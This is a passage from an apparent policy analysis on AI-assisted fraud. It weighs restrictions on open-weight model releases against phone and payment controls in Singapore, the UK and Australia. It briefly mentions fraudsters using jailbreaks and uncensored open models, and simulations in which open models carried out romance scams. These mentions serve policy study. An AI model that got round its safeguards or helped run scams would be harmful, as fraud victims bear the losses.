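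The same added effort can thus prevent all of one person's fraud and none of another's. A restriction reduces the amount stolen mostly by driving out fraudsters who are close to quitting, and nobody has measured how many there are.

The voice crew can buy a fake voice recording cheaply from a commercial service. A live face-swap from Haotian costs thousands of dollars, which could deter a beginner but not a gang that expects a six-figure payment from a company.

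### Results from controls on phones and payments

Governments and companies can also add friction at the steps where offenders reach their victims and collect the money. Three countries have published results.

| Country | Control | Measured change | Sign that offenders moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Registration of sender names for text messages, compulsory since January 2023 | Text-message scams down 70% in three months | All scam cases up 68% from the first half of 2022 to the first half of 2023 |
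| United Kingdom | Payment firms must refund many scam victims, since October 2024 | Value of domestic scam payments down about 21% | Scam payments sent abroad up from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025 |
| Australia | A national programme linking government, police and industry | Losses in 2025 about 30% below their peak | Losses from online contact up 21% in 2025 |

Singapore's rule covers texts that display a name, such as a bank's, instead of a phone number. An organisation must register the name, and phones label messages from unregistered senders "Likely-SCAM". IMDA, the telecommunications regulator, reported the 70% fall. Phone companies there also block calls from abroad that display a local number. Foreign calls showing Singapore's country code fell from about 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million in the same months of 2023. Neither measure depends on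 what the message or caller says, so it makes no difference whether a person, a closed model or an open model wrote the words.

But scammers had other ways to reach people, and blocking one channel evidently did not stop fraud from growing overall. Police counted 13,576 scam cases in the first half of 2022, 22,853 a year later and 26,563 in the first half of 2024. In the first half of 2026, scammers first approached people through online platforms in 89% of cases.

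The total has since fallen, to 16,821 cases in the first half of 2026, and losses fell from S$522 million to S$411 million over the same two years. Text-message scams fell by a further 65% from 2024 to 2025 and phone scams by 19%, according to a parliamentary answer from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026). By then the government was acting against almost every step of a scam. It limited how many SIM cards one person could hold, ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation, and introduced caning for people who supply scammers with SIM cards. Police investigated more than 2,900 mules and scammers in the first half of 2026. The figures don't show how much each measure contributed, but the total fell only after many of them were in place. Some frauds still grew, and losses to business email compromise nearly tripled to S$57.3 million.

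The British rule acts on payment and cash-out. It covers authorised push payment scams, in which the victim is tricked into making a bank transfer. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the refund equally, up to £85,000 per claim. Before the rule, most receiving banks had little financial reason to look for mule accounts among their customers.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, estimates that the value of the covered scams fell by £73 million a year compared with 2023. The rule added between £44 million and £56 million a year to payment firms' costs. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not cut it at all. The firms with the most to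 lose improved most, which suggests that the rule caused at least part of the fall. However, they might have improved anyway, and the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

If displacement caused the whole £39 million rise in scam payments abroad, £34 million of the estimated £73 million annual saving would remain, or about a tenth of the earlier losses. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rule doesn't cover, also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were rising before the rule and the £73 million estimate already reflects many of them. A more serious gap is that the evaluation could not assess the investment frauds that scam compounds specialise in, because these can take 18 months on average to come to light.

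UK Finance, another British source, reports a rise in scam claims in 2025. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) explains that UK Finance counts claims when firms close them, whereas Frontier Economics dates each scam by when the payment was made.

Australia's results are mixed. The ACCC, the consumer regulator, puts reported losses at A$2.18 billion in 2025, 7.8% higher than in 2024 but 29.7% below their peak, in *Continued action critical to combat fraud*. According to MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting*, scam contacts by text message fell from 77,365 to 29,058 in a year, while losses from scams that began with online contact rose. Singapore saw a similar shift after 2023. In early 2026, losses reported to Scamwatch, the public reporting service, were 17% lower than a year before, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down*.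 Australia passed a scam prevention law in February 2025, but Consumer Action complains in *Wrong direction* that the law was still "gathering dust" more than a year later, so the 2025 figures are weak evidence of how well the duties it imposes work.

Controls on contact channels therefore moved much of the fraud elsewhere, as a model restriction would. The British payment rule seems to have kept more of its effect, though it also has gaps that offenders can use. Its estimated saving is about a fifth, or a tenth after a generous allowance for displacement, and applies to only one category of fraud. That is still several times the 3% estimated for removing every open model, even with the most favourable inputs.

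### The arguments over restricting releases

Supporters of restriction can point to evidence that safeguards hinder offenders. Members of criminal forums complained for two years that jailbreaks stopped working, and some gave up on them. An open model without safeguards lets those people avoid this problem. Because the friction mainly affects beginners, it may also keep some of them from becoming skilled fraudsters, a benefit that a one-year estimate of D does not include.

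They also argue that release is irreversible. A developer can delay publishing a model but cannot take it back once it is published, as Microsoft found with VibeVoice. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what it costs and what it might reveal. Suppose a six-month delay costs honest users £20 million and has a 5% chance of uncovering a danger that would otherwise cost victims £300 million. The expected saving is £15 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. At a 10% chance, the expected saving is £30 million and the delay is worthwhile. No one has good figures for the cost or the expected saving, and the calculation works only if competitors do not release something similar in the meantime.

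The third argument is about where the technology is heading. Open models trail the best closed ones by months, and offenders may soon use them to run whole scams instead of writing single messages. A rule adopted only after statistics show clear harm would come too late, because the model responsible would already be on thousands of computers.

Opponents of restrictions argue that fraudsters have substitutes for nearly everything open models do for them today, including older open models that no rule can withdraw. The evidence for this is strong for text and recorded voices, but weaker for live impersonation and autonomous agents.

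They add that honest users would bear much of the burden of restrictions. Privacy rules can require a bank or a university to run its models locally. People who fight fraud also want models that will pose as someone else. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, simulate AI agents that pose as victims until a scammer reveals a mule account, which a bank can then close.

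In the simulation's standard case, such agents make up 30% of the people a scammer contacts and obtain account details in 23% of their conversations. The scammer would then lose an account in about one conversation in 15, and a stock of 50 accounts would last about 750 conversations if the scammer could not replace them. Scamming becomes unprofitable when agents make up between 55% and 60% of contacts. A compound that messages tens of thousands of people a month would have to encounter a similar number of agents, which seems a long way off, and most of the simulation's inputs are assumptions. But the approach directly targets accounts, which are the scarce resource, and a defender could run it on an open model without paying for each message or running into refusals.

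The strongest argument against relying on release restrictions is that payment controls reach every offender, however the message was written. When a British bank finds and closes a mule account, the account is lost to fraudsters who use ChatGPT, those who use an uncensored Llama and those who write their own messages. A release restriction affects at most the first two groups, and mainly the second. Supporters of restriction can fairly answer that a government can do both, and that payment controls do nothing about fraud paid in cryptocurrency or cash. Restriction could therefore supplement payment controls, and should be judged by what it adds to them.

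In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

Some of the evidence missing when the decision was made not to restrict open models now exists. Interviews and forum studies suggest that fraudsters mostly chose closed models up to 2025, which supports that decision. In simulations from late 2026, however, open models completed a romance scam that closed models did not, which supports restriction. People are also publishing uncensored models nearly four times as fast as they were before November 2025. Since 2024, the argument for restriction has become much stronger for agents that run a whole fraud, though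 only in tests with compliant victims, but not for ordinary text.

A narrower restriction, like Microsoft's decision to leave voice copying out of its later speech model, avoids some of the objections because most honest users lose little. A customer service line or an audiobook rarely needs a particular stranger's voice. A similar limit on software that combines live face-swapping with a matching voice would address the step where offenders have the fewest good substitutes. It would be more useful if paid voice services also checked that speakers had agreed to have their voices copied, and if vendors such as Haotian could no longer reach customers or take payments.
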